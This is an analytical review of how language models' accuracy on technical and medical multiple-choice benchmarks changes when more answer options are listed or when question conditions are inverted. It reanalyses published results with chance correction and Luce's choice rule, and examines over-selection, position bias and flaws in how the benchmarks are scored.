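# How language models fail when answer options are added or conditions inverted in technical multiple-choice tests

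## How much accuracy do models lose when more answer options are listed?

Multiple-choice tests are a common way to measure what a language model knows because a program can mark them. Most offer four or five options per question, only one of which is right. The wrong ones are called distractors. With so few options, a model can do well by ruling out implausible ones, without being sure of the answer. Researchers test for this with distractor expansion, in which they add wrong options to a question, leave the rest unchanged, and run the model again.

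Reported losses range from nothing measurable to nine-tenths of the original score. Much of that variation comes from the tests rather than the models, because several studies changed something else when they added options.

### Four to ten options on maintenance rules

In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) turned 118 maintenance rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. Engineers wrote the rules for equipment such as boilers, chillers and air handling units. Each rule links sensor conditions that hold for a set time to a fault and its likely causes. In one question, a chiller is idle but has drawn more than 5 kW for three hours. The right answer is that an oil heater could be running, and the distractors are excessive cooling, clogged filters and surplus equipment left on.

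The basic version lists four options. The harder version, DiagnosticIQ Pro, lists ten but keeps the same equipment description, conditions and right answer. De Silva and colleagues ran 29 models on both. Their main measure is macro accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each of 16 equipment types. This gives air handling units, which account for 58% of the questions, the same weight as pumps.

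Claude Opus 4.6, the best scorer, fell from 73.6% with four options to 59.8% with more. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored within a point of it on four options, lost 14 and 15 points. Only five of the 29 models stayed above 50%, and each lost about a fifth of its four-option score.

De Silva and colleagues describe losses ranging from 19% for frontier models to over 60% for smaller ones, but the losses don't consistently follow model size. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, dropped from 65.4% to 24.8%. That 62% loss was as large as the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model. IBM's Granite 3.3, with only 8 billion parameters, kept a larger share of its score than Claude 4 Sonnet did. One model, gpt-oss-120b, rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.8%. Its initial score was so close to the 25% expected from blind guessing that something other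 than the number of options was probably causing its errors.

The number of options in the models' answers sorts them better. Models are prompted to select "the correct option(s)" and return a list, although every question has exactly one right answer, and an answer scores only if it matches the key. On average, o1 listed 1.1 options when given four and 2.6 when given ten. The table gives macro accuracy for nine of the models and, where De Silva and colleagues report it, the average number of options per answer on the ten-option version.

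| Model | Four options | Ten options | Share of score lost | Options per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 59.8% | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.6% | 56.6% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 59.5% | 42.4% | 29% | 1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 63.2% | 41.1% | 35% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0% | 41.4% | 38% | 1.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.5% | 33.4% | 47% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.1% | 24.7% | 53% | 1.8 |
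| o1 | 65.4% | 24.8% | 62% | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46.9% | 17.7% | 62% | 2.5 |

Among the 19 models with a reported answer length on the ten-option version, the two that kept closest to a single option lost the smallest share of their scores, and the two that lost the most listed two or three options. The relation between answer length and score loss is loose for the models in between, as Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro show. DiagnosticIQ Pro therefore partly measures whether a model commits to one answer without being told to. Such hedging is a nuisance in a tool for technicians, but it differs from being unable to tell one cause from another, and a prompt that demanded exactly one option might remove much of it.

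Most of the loss also comes from selection questions, which ask which option best fits the conditions and make up 77% of the total. Elimination questions ask which option does not fit. All 23 models with a published breakdown lost more accuracy on selection than on elimination. Opus 4.6 fell from 77.4% to 54.4% on selection but only from 78.9% to 73.4% on elimination, and o1 fell from 68.5% to 16.7% on selection and from 78.5% to 58.5% on elimination. Claude 3.5 Haiku ended at 3.4% on selection, well below the 10% expected from picking one option at random, as one would expect from a model that keeps listing several options.

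These breakdowns pool all the questions instead of averaging by equipment type. When the questions are pooled, Opus 4.6 loses 19 points overall, more than the headline figure of 13.8.

De Silva and colleagues suggest that ranking plausible causes is harder than spotting an unsupported one, but the design of their questions offers a plainer explanation. The right answer to an elimination question comes from an unrelated rule, so it stands out however long the list becomes. The wrong options are causes from the rule being tested. Each rule has only a few, so the number of options varies from rule to rule, and elimination questions may have gained fewer options than selection questions did.

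The losses also differ by equipment. Opus 4.6 lost most on pumps (27.4 points), heat exchangers (25.0) and cooling towers (24.5). It lost least on meters (1.7), backup power supplies (5.0) and boilers (5.9), and its score on power distribution units stayed at 60%. De Silva and colleagues point out that the equipment with the largest losses has rules spanning several connected subsystems. A cooling tower, for example, depends on the chiller and the weather. This may explain the losses, but the collection has only five rules for pumps, four for cooling towers and one for backup power supplies, so a single awkward rule could change any of these figures a lot.

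DiagnosticIQ Pro not only added more options but also made the added ones more plausible. For the four-option selection questions, the generating program drew distractors from the 25 rules least similar to the one in question, based on a numerical comparison of their text. Some of these distractors were easy to dismiss. For example, one question about a pump offers an overwritten lighting schedule as a possible cause. The program drew the additional distractors from similar rules. The 13.8-point drop therefore combines the effects of both changes, and the published results don't separate them.

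De Silva and colleagues fit a regression that predicts whether Opus 4.6 answers a question correctly, and the number of options has no significant effect (p = 0.449). In the main text, they take this to mean that the quality of the distractors matters more than their number. In the appendix, they take the same coefficient as confirmation that larger option sets lower accuracy. The coefficient supports neither reading, because the regression covers only the basic version, where the number of options barely varies.

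They also tested a much simpler method on both versions. It turns the question and each option into vectors and picks the option whose vector is closest to the question's, without any reasoning. Its macro accuracy fell from 52.7% to 38.9%, a drop of almost exactly as many points as Opus 4.6 lost. On the ten-option version, it still beat 16 of the 29 language models. That ranking depends heavily on how accuracy is averaged. When all questions are pooled, the method scores 23.4% and beats only five models.

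### Two earlier ten-option tests

De Silva and colleagues took the ten-option format from two earlier benchmarks. They describe their own accuracy losses as comparable to the 16 to 33% drops on MMLU-Pro, which Yubo Wang and colleagues published in 2024 as a successor to the general-knowledge test MMLU. That comparison is shaky because MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten and also replaced easy questions with harder ones that need more reasoning. Lower scores on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU therefore can't be attributed to the extra options alone. The figures also describe models from 2024, so they are best treated as historical.

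The other benchmark, *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025), comes from an overlapping team at IBM. It tests whether models know which sensors give early warning of which failures in ten kinds of industrial machine, from fans to steam turbines. Its 2,667 single-answer questions originally had between two and five options. For the ten-option test, the team added new distractors to bring every question up to ten options and shuffled the order.

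o1's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 5.7%. The best of the 13 models in the published results, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 10.7%. Constantinides and colleagues write that added distractors cap the maximum achievable accuracy at 12%. That is consistent with these models' scores, but nothing in the stated design prevents a model from answering every question correctly.

With ten options, o1 scored below the 10% expected from picking one at random, though it had answered three-fifths of the original questions correctly. This was partly because it selected too many options. The prompt does not specify how many are correct, and o1 selected 3.7 on average. But its selections included the correct answer only 41% of the time, compared with 37% expected from choosing that many at random. Llama 4 Scout selected 7.8 options on average and included the correct one 80% of the time, compared with 78% by chance.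 These results suggest that the models were barely better than chance at identifying the relevant sensor, although they had done so reasonably well when the list was shorter.

Another result also suggests that the test may be faulty. o1, o1-preview, o3-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano all scored between 5.5% and 5.7%, with answers of nearly identical length, even though GPT-4.1 nano had trailed o1 by almost 19 points on the original questions. Models that differ this much do not usually get such similar scores. An answer key that no longer matched the shuffled options would produce this pattern, and some other fault in how the longer lists were put together might too. Until someone rules out such faults, the 12% figure is poor evidence about how models handle distractors.

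### Tests that changed only the number of options

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *CLEAR*, using existing medical exam questions. They paired the right answer with one, two or three distractors, and also with four on the one exam that had five options. Each time, they drew the distractors at random from the question's own wrong options, so the distractors were equally good on average at every length and only their number changed.

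The study tested 17 models on three sets of questions: MedQA, from the United States medical licensing exam; MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams; and difficult real cases that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* publishes with the question "What would you do next?" The 15 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered 1,200 questions from each set. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 answered 400.

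Every added distractor lowered accuracy. On MedQA, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model lost 14 points when a second distractor was added and another 7 with a third. The largest, nearly fifty times the size, lost 7 and then 4. Scale helped less on the real cases, and barely at all with the third distractor. On those cases, the small model lost 14 points and then 7.4, while the large one lost 10 and then 7.1. For most models, the first addition lowered accuracy more than later ones, partly because the chance of guessing correctly also falls most at that step.

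Each extra distractor lowered accuracy by about as much when the models were told to reason step by step as when they were not. The rate at which they chose "None of the above" when the right answer was missing fell even faster. The results from Guo and colleagues show that the number of options alone affects accuracy, for strong models as well as weak ones, but they stop at five options and leave the range between five and ten untested.

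Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, tested models with far more than ten options. The models had to find the one misspelled sentence in a list of otherwise correct Korean sentences. Spelling suits this test because the answer can be checked and the right and wrong options look alike. Lee and Son used three Korean spell checkers to identify errors and kept only the sentences on which all three agreed.

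Lee and Son's design isolates the effect of the number of options unusually well. They used the same 30 misspelled target sentences throughout, placing each one in lists of 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They ran 1,000 trials for each target at each length, randomly drawing the distractors and shuffling the list every time. They did this with two pools of distractors: a full pool of all the sentences and an easy pool of the simpler half, graded by features such as length and number of clauses. Results can therefore be compared across list lengths with the pool held fixed, or across pools with the length held fixed.

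| Model | Easy pool, 4 options | Easy pool, 100 options | Full pool, 4 options | Full pool, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 98.9% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE-4.0 | 99.8% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 14.0% |

The last three models in the table come from Korean companies. With simple distractors, going from 4 options to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by one point and A.X-4.0's by less than three. With distractors from the full pool, the drops were 13 and 32 points. The lists were equally long in both cases, so for these models the content of the list mattered far more than its length. DiagnosticIQ Pro is therefore hard to treat as a test of list length, since its added distractors were more confusable than the original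 ones. EXAONE-4.0 and Gemini 3 Pro were indistinguishable with four easy options but 28 points apart with 100, so scores near the ceiling reveal little about how models differ.

A list of a hundred sentences makes a long prompt, and length alone can lower a model's accuracy. To test the effect of length, Lee and Son padded the prompts with irrelevant material: Korean prose, English text, strings of symbols, and meaningless lists, placed either before or after the question. The padding brought prompts to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), so a padded short list was about as long as an unpadded list of a hundred. The accuracy of the two Gemini models and A.X-4.0 remained stable. With a hundred options, changing the kind of padding moved it by at most 14 points, and usually by much less. Lee and Son conclude that telling the candidates apart is the main difficulty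 and prompt length is a secondary one.

The conclusion is reasonable for those three models, but the measure records only the gap between the best and worst padding, so it would not detect harm that every kind of padding caused equally. The conclusion is weaker for the other two models. HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy on the easy pool varied by 47 points depending on the padding, and EXAONE-4.0's by 19, with English text being especially harmful. Some of their decline at a hundred options may well come from a general difficulty with cluttered prompts.

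Those two models also began to favor early options. On the full pool with a hundred options, HyperCLOVAX-Think chose 71% of its answers from the first 20 sentences and EXAONE-4.0 chose 64%, although the random order put the misspelled sentence there only about a fifth of the time. They almost never picked from the last 20. The Gemini models spread their answers across the list even when they were wrong, which suggests that they were confusing sentences with one another rather than choosing by position. A.X-4.0 slightly favored options near the end. Two models can thus lose accuracy on the same long list for different reasons, which a single accuracy figure does not distinguish.

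### When a longer list costs nothing

In one study, more than doubling the number of options did not significantly change the accuracy of some models. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, tested 300 school mathematics problems with 5 options and with 11. Both versions used the same three kinds of distractor in equal numbers. One kind was within 5% of the true answer, another was 20% off, and the third combined figures from the problem at random. The five-option version had one of each kind, and the eleven-option version had three. Every list ended with "Something else".

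In late 2024, Song and colleagues compared models' accuracy on questions with five and 11 options. They reasoned that extra options should not affect a model that does the calculation, but should lower the accuracy of one that guesses or tries the options one by one. GPT-4o and two small Llama models showed no significant difference in final answers. Across three arrangements that varied the position of the right answer, GPT-4o did marginally better with 11 options in two. GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B did better with five in some arrangements, Gemma by as much as 22 points. These models are now old, so their individual scores matter less than the finding that listing 11 options does not necessarily reduce accuracy.

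Longer lists may do no harm when a model can find the answer before looking at the options, as it can with a sum. A DiagnosticIQ selection question can't be answered this way because it asks for the most likely cause among those listed, so a model has to compare each candidate with the others.

In the second half of the same study, Song and colleagues repeated the comparison on 300 deduction problems, in which a model must chain together three stated facts and ignore two irrelevant ones. The answers to these problems also exist independently of the list, yet all five models' scores differed significantly between 5 and 11 options, mostly in favour of 5. GPT-4o scored between 3 and 8 points higher with the shorter list. It was also weaker at deduction when given no options and asked for a short answer, getting 82% of the problems right, compared with 92% in mathematics. The longer list may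 therefore have been harmless in mathematics as much because the problems were easier as because of the kind of question.

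## How much of that loss would any imperfect chooser show?

On selection questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% with four options and 54.4% with ten, a loss of 23 points. Anyone who is unsure of an answer does worse when the list gets longer, so the loss is evidence of brittleness only if it is larger than the drop an ordinary, imperfect chooser would show. The size of the chooser's drop depends on what kind of mistakes it makes.

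### Correcting for lucky guesses

The simplest correction removes the points that blind guessing earns. With K options, guessing scores 1/K on average, which is 25% for four options and 10% for ten. Chance-corrected accuracy is

(accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Lee and Son use this formula because raw accuracies at different list lengths are not directly comparable. For Opus on selection questions it gives (0.774 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.70 with four options and (0.544 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.49 with ten. That is a loss of 29%, against 30% for the raw scores, so the correction hardly changes the picture.

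The formula assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses evenly among all the options. If such a model scored 77.4% with four options, it could answer 70% of the questions without guessing. With ten options, it would guess a tenth of the remaining 30% correctly and score 73%. The drop in lucky guesses therefore explains between four and five of the 23 points.

Few test-takers work this way. A model may partly know the right answer and lean towards it, but still choose a distractor that sounds better. Each added distractor then creates another chance of error, which the chance correction doesn't account for.

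### Luce's choice rule

A rule named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce covers the half-knowing chooser. Each option has a strength, which measures how tempting it is, and the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of everything on the list. Suppose that the right answer has strength v and every distractor has strength u. The probability of a right answer is then

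v / (v + (K − 1)u)

and the odds of a right answer, meaning right answers per wrong one, are v / ((K − 1)u). The odds are inversely proportional to K − 1, the number of distractors. Going from four options to ten raises that number from three to nine and divides the odds by three, although the chooser is no worse than before.

Opus's 77.4% corresponds to odds of 0.774 / 0.226, or 3.42 to 1. Dividing those odds by three gives 1.14 to 1, or 53%, and Opus actually scored 54.4%. De Silva and colleagues do not make this comparison, and the predictions in the table are new calculations from their published selection scores.

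| Model | Four options, observed | Ten options, if it knows or guesses | Ten options, Luce's rule | Ten options, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 73% | 53% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 72% | 52% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 70% | 50% | 53.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.1% | 67% | 46% | 48.8% |
| o1 | 68.5% | 62% | 42% | 16.7% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 57.5% | 49% | 31% | 29.1% |
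| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.1% | 27% | 18% | 3.4% |

Of the 23 models with published selection scores, five (the first four in the table and Claude Sonnet 4.6) did at least as well as Luce's rule predicts. The other 18 fell short by between one point (Llama 3.1 405B) and 25 (o1). The rule predicts that the odds of a right answer will fall by a factor of three, but they fell by a factor of 11 for o1 and 18 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rule can therefore account for the large drops of the leading models, but those of o1 and Haiku need another explanation. We can't do the same calculation for elimination questions, because they vary in their number of options.

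The calculation assumes that the model gives exactly one answer, that the added distractors are as tempting as the original ones, that an option's strength doesn't depend on the other options, and that all questions are equally hard.

The last assumption makes the leading models look better than they should. A model that is certain of the right answer on 77% of questions and always wrong on the rest would lose no accuracy with six more distractors. Any real mixture of easy and hard questions falls between that case and the uniform one, so 53% is the lowest average the rule can give for Opus if the new distractors are no more tempting than the old ones.

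De Silva and colleagues report that difficulty is uneven, with a model's accuracy varying from rule to rule by a standard deviation of 22 points on average. With about 44 selection questions per rule, chance alone would produce about 7 points if every question were equally hard. Suppose that Opus's accuracy also has a 22-point standard deviation between rules and follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions. Luce's rule then predicts about 62% with ten options instead of 53%. Any chooser with Opus's mix of strong and weak rules would therefore lose roughly 16 of the 23 points Opus lost, leaving about 7 to explain. Added distractors about twice as tempting as the original ones would account for those 7 points, which fits the way the generating program picked them.

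The same adjustment also raises the predictions for the other models, though less for the weaker ones. It increases the shortfalls of o1 and Haiku.

### Do real models follow the rule?

The assumption that an option's strength doesn't depend on the rest of the list is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The classic objection to it concerns near-copies. A commuter is equally likely to drive or take the red bus. If the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, Luce's rule gives each of the three options a one-third chance, although a sensible commuter would still drive half the time. DiagnosticIQ contains such near-copies. One question about an air handling unit lists both "Belts are loose or broken" and "Broken Belt" as possible causes. Adding a near-copy of an existing distractor should lower accuracy less than adding a distinct one.

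In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested the assumption with almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They asked Jev to sort short texts, such as customers' questions to a bank, into categories. For each text, they measured the odds between the right category and its strongest wrong rival, then added a third category. Under Luce's rule, this addition should not change the odds between the first two.

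The odds shifted with every kind of category the team added, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, compared with just under 1.2 when an identical call was repeated. Even an off-topic category that received at most 0.1% of the probability had a measurable effect. When the third option paraphrased the original wrong category, the right category's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's rule predicted a fall to about 49%.

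Rajput and colleagues also extended the lists to 255 options. Accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 81.4% when they added off-topic categories, and by about 1.5 points when they added related categories first. The strongest wrong option had been on the list from the start, and few of the added options were tempting. These results suggest that a longer list does not have to reduce accuracy much by itself.

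A small language model departed further from independence. It read all the options in its prompt, as the models in DiagnosticIQ do, and adding a single option typically shifted its odds of choosing one option over another by a factor of two to three. Luce's rule is therefore a baseline for judging a loss rather than a description of how language models choose.

Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, measured how far real losses depart from the yardstick. They tested Laya, a small neural network that reads a text, a question and the options in one pass, on lists of between 2 and 35 options. The lists were nested, so that each longer list contained all the shorter ones for the same text. They then fitted the relation

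log(odds of a right answer) = a − c · log(K − 1)

where a is the log-odds with two options and c measures how strongly accuracy responds to added distractors. Equally tempting, independent distractors give c = 1, which is the case worked out above. A model that added distractors never affect has c = 0.

The fitted slope c was between 0.68 and 0.88 for two versions of the model on four sets of questions. Khan and colleagues attribute slopes below 1 to some distractors being more confusable than others. Once the most confusable one is on the list, the next few add less difficulty. An uneven mix of easy and hard questions would also flatten the slope.

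Within its range, the relation predicted accuracy well. Fitted on lists of up to six options, it predicted accuracy for seven to twelve options with an average error of 0.6 points, compared with 3.1 when c was fixed at 1. For one set with up to 24 options, the average error beyond twelve options was 1.2 points. The relation failed on a set of 35 categories merged from five kinds of question. With all 35 options, it predicted 50% and 69% for the two versions, which scored 42% and 54%.

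Khan and colleagues also rejected independence between options. As they lengthened the list, the odds of the model choosing the right answer over any given wrong option rose. They had predicted the opposite for one of the two versions. They then paired the right answer with each wrong option in two-option questions. The strength of the strongest wrong option predicted the model's errors on the long lists better than the number of wrong options it chose over the right answer. Yet in 22 to 38% of the long-list errors, the model had chosen the right answer in every pair.

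Slopes of 0.68 to 0.88 would put Opus between 57% and 62% on DiagnosticIQ with ten options, above its actual 54.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro would score between 55% and 61%, a range that includes its actual 56.7%. But this extrapolation goes far beyond the evidence. Khan and colleagues tested one small encoder on synthetic English texts that a language model had written and labeled. They also drew the distractors at random, whereas those in DiagnosticIQ Pro are chosen to be hard.

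Lee and Son's spelling test allows a rough check on large language models because only the number of distractors changed between its 4-option and 100-option lists. The scores on the full pool of sentences imply slopes of 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, close to the middle of Khan and colleagues' range. The slopes for the Korean models differ more, at 0.52 for A.X-4.0, 0.94 for EXAONE-4.0 and 1.10 for HyperCLOVAX-Think. With only two list lengths per model, we can't tell whether the relation holds for lengths in between.

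EXAONE-4.0's accuracy fell from 81% with three distractors to 14% with 99. Luce's rule predicts a fall to 12% from that starting score, so the size of the drop alone is not evidence of a breakdown. However, the model tended to pick early sentences, which suggests that it did break down in some way. Agreement with the rule therefore does not prove that a model weighed the options sensibly.

### Why some models lost far more

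The most likely reason for the excess losses of o1 and Haiku is that they tend to list several options, which scores zero even when the right cause is among them. Luce's rule assumes a single choice, so it can't account for this.

De Silva and colleagues describe their published averages of options per answer in two ways. The text defines them as the number of options in a model's answer, while the table captions define them as the number of options in the question. Only the first can be right, since averages of 1.2 to 2.6 can't describe questions with ten options. The results for o1 also fit the first definition. A right answer contains exactly one option. Pooled over all questions, o1 was right 26.1% of the time with ten options, and its wrong answers contained 3.1 options on average. The overall average is therefore 0.261 × 1 + 0.739 × 3.1 = 2.55, which matches the reported 2.6.

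Models that listed more options fell further below the Luce predictions. The ten models that averaged two or more options per answer scored an average of 13 points below their predictions, and the nine that averaged fewer than two scored 5 points below. Of these 19 models, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat its prediction, and it averaged 1.2 options per answer. The four newest of the 23 models all beat their predictions, but De Silva and colleagues don't report how many options they averaged. The reported averages combine selection and elimination questions, so they only roughly describe selection questions.

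A model that takes the prompt's "option(s)" literally has to choose among every possible combination of options instead of picking one. K options allow 2^K − 1 combinations, which is 15 for four options and 1,023 for ten. The wording probably comes from a test in which some questions have several right answers. Constantinides and colleagues used the same prompt setting for the 5,629 questions in FailureSensorIQ that have more than one right answer. On questions with exactly two right answers, several recent models they tried gave exactly the right pair less than 21% of the time.

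Changing a question's form can lead models to select extra options even when the number of options stays the same. In *PertEval*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) reworded and reformatted questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, for instance by asking models to judge each option separately. When only questions answered correctly in both forms counted, GPT-4 scored 25.8 points lower than on the original test. The decline came mainly from models selecting additional wrong options, which became up to 9.7 points more common for GPT-4 and up to 27.7 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the right options but were unsure about plausible wrong ones. The models tested are now long out of date.

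Scores below the 10% guessing rate support the same conclusion. Like Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B (8.9%), Gemini 2.0 Flash (8.4%) and Qwen3 8B (7.1%) scored below that rate on selection questions. All four models chose more than two options per answer on average.

Very tempting distractors could also push a model below 10%, because a model drawn to a wrong answer does worse than one that guesses. By Luce's rule, if Haiku had always picked a single option, each of the six added distractors would need to be about 4.5 times as tempting as the right answer. With the original distractors, the right answer was almost twice as tempting as each wrong one. A reversal that strong is conceivable on some questions but hard to believe as an average.

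The errors give little sign of such a pull. For each wrong answer, De Silva and colleagues ranked the wrong options by how close they were in meaning to the right one (1 = closest). With nine wrong options, random errors would average about rank 5. The average across models was 4.3, with o1 at 4.6 and Haiku at 4.4, so the models' wrong choices were only slightly closer to the right answer than random ones would be. This is weak evidence, because a distractor can be tempting without resembling the right answer, and De Silva and colleagues do not explain how they ranked answers that contained several options. Counting how often the longer answers included the right cause would be a more direct test.

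### More distractors or better ones?

Over-selection doesn't explain how the longer list affected models that mostly gave one answer. Opus's unexplained 7 points could come from the added distractors being more plausible, but the number of distractors increased at the same time, so we can't confirm this from the scores on the two versions.

The regression that De Silva and colleagues fitted to Opus's answers can't either. It estimates how the log-odds of a right answer change with a question's logical connectives, its mathematical and comparison operations, its length and its number of options. The coefficient for the number of options is −0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.083 to 0.037, which includes zero.

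The regression covers only the basic version, in which the number of options varies only among elimination questions. The coefficient therefore mixes any effect of list length with differences between question types and between rules, and it doesn't measure what happens when a list grows to ten options.

The regression also has no feature for how tempting the distractors are, so it can't support the main text's interpretation that their quality matters more than their number. It doesn't support the appendix's opposite interpretation either, because a real effect of list length should have made the coefficient clearly negative.

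Separating the effects of the number and quality of distractors would require two more versions of the test, one with ten options from dissimilar rules and one with four options from similar rules. Lee and Son crossed the two factors in this way. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by about one point with a longer list alone and about one point with harder sentences alone, but by 14 points with both. Because the effects can combine this way, subtraction gives only one possible split of Opus's loss, 16 points for number and 7 for quality, and counting the harder distractors first would give different shares.

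## What do models answer when the conditions are inverted?

Unlike DiagnosticIQ Pro, which changes only the list of answers, the DiagnosticIQ Aug variant of the benchmark changes the conditions. De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in each question, so that "above 5 kW" became "below 5 kW" and "at most" became "at least". They kept the listed causes and added one option, "None of the above".

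When the conditions are inverted, only "None of the above" is scored as right. The reasoning is that the engineers' rule no longer applies once the readings point the other way, so the original answer loses its support, and the other listed causes never had any. On this view, a model that works out what the conditions imply will switch to "None of the above", while one that relies on the question looking familiar will keep the original answer.

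### The answers of eight models

De Silva and colleagues publish the full breakdown of answers for three models. The first column of figures shows how often each model was right on the basic version, pooled over all questions. The other three columns show its answers after the inversion.

| Model | Right on the basic version | Original answer | "None of the above" | Another option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
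| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 63.4% | 20.7% | 15.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 61.4% | 50.2% | 15.5% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Small | 60.2% | 48.8% | 16.6% | 34.6% |

All three models chose the original answer about three times as often as "None of the above". The Mistral models also chose one of the other listed causes about twice as often as "None of the above", so even when they didn't choose the original answer, they usually scored zero.

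De Silva and colleagues later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-120b. None of the eight models chose "None of the above" on more than 24.0% of the inverted questions, and five kept the original answer on at least 48%. The paper gives no individual figures for the five added models. But the first three models all kept the original answer on more than 48% of the questions, so two of the added models must have kept it on at least 48%, and the other three on less. Those three chose "None of the above" at most 24% of the time, so they must have given some other wrong answer on more than 28% of the questions. One of them is probably gpt-oss-120b, because it answered only 26% of the basic questions correctly and so seldom gave the original answer in the first place.

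De Silva and colleagues conclude that current models recognize maintenance rules as templates instead of evaluating their conditions. Opus scored highest on the basic version but kept the original answer most often, which they find striking. They think this suggests that more capable models are more confidently wrong here, not more careful.

The comparison between models doesn't hold up because Opus had more original answers to keep. The "original answer" is the option that was right before the inversion, whether or not the model had chosen it, and Opus chose it more often on the basic version. Dividing each model's share of original answers by its accuracy on the basic version gives 82% for Opus, 82% for Mistral Medium and 81% for Mistral Small. (This assumes that the published split pools all questions, as such splits usually do.) By this measure, Opus, the strongest model, was no more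 likely than the other two to keep the original answer. The team also didn't measure confidence in this test, so the word "confidently" is unsupported.

All three models repeated about four-fifths of their originally correct answers after the conditions were inverted. Repeating them is a failure only if the inversion made those answers wrong.

### Is "None of the above" really the right answer?

The scoring depends on the inference that if the rule no longer applies, none of the listed causes is right. This isn't valid in general, because a rule that links certain readings to a likely cause doesn't imply that the cause is absent whenever the readings differ.

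The question about the idle chiller, whose right answer is an oil heater, shows the difficulty. Reversing the comparison changes only the power condition, because the run status is an equality (0, meaning stopped) and has no direction to reverse. The inverted question therefore describes a stopped chiller that has drawn less than 5 kW for three hours.

The inverted condition covers both a chiller that draws 2 kW and one that draws no power. At 2 kW, an oil heater is still the best explanation on the list, because a heater that keeps the oil warm should draw a modest, steady amount of power while the machine is idle. Clogged filters and excessive cooling, two of the other listed causes, explain the draw no better than before. If the chiller draws no power, there is nothing to explain, and "None of the above" is right. This illustration applies the published procedure to a published question,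 and the corresponding item in DiagnosticIQ Aug may differ.

The wording of the questions adds to the problem. The chiller question asks what "could explain" the state of the equipment, so a cause only has to be possible. Others ask for the "MOST likely cause among the options". Taken literally, such a question has an answer as long as one listed cause is likelier than the rest, even if it is very unlikely. Even the original chiller question isn't clear-cut. An engineer rated a model's explanation of it 10 out of 10 and liked its hint that surplus equipment could also be the cause, since an auxiliary component was on.

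Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) encountered this problem in *WiCkeD*, which adds "None of the above" to existing tests. They distinguish questions with a single correct answer from questions with a single best answer. Removing the only correct answer makes "None of the above" right, whereas removing the best answer makes the next-best option right. They trained a classifier to find best-answer questions, which made up about 20% of MMLU and two tests derived from it, and left those questions unchanged. DiagnosticIQ Aug has no comparable filter, although its questions are largely worded as best-answer questions. It also leaves the former best answer on the list.

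Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a similar screen in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. They accept a question only if it has one definite, verifiable answer and its options don't form a natural sequence. For example, they exclude a question about what an unborn animal is called once it has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but without that option, "an embryo", the stage just before, becomes a reasonable choice.

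Applying such criteria takes judgment. Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o label the questions and compared its labels with human ones on a sample of 200. The labels agreed on 72.4% of the sample. They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, but kappa is agreement corrected for chance and can't exceed the raw agreement, so at least one figure is wrong. If people and a model disagree this often about trivia questions, the status of "None of the above" in a maintenance question is unlikely to be obvious.

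Some inversions work as intended. For example, one rule applies when a computer room's air conditioner is running but the air returning to it is at most 3 °F warmer than the air it supplies, which means the unit is removing very little heat. After inversion, the returning air is at least 3 °F warmer. That is normal for a working unit, so no fault on any list would explain it.

Other inversions produce conditions that contradict each other. A sample question about an air handling unit requires an outside temperature above 37 °F and below the setpoint, the temperature that the system aims for. Reversing each comparison separately changes this to below 37 °F and above the setpoint. Since a building's setpoint is normally well above 37 °F, no temperature satisfies both. A model could reasonably answer "None of the above" to impossible readings. It could also choose "Control system sent the wrong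 command", one of the listed causes, because such readings might point to a fault in the controls.

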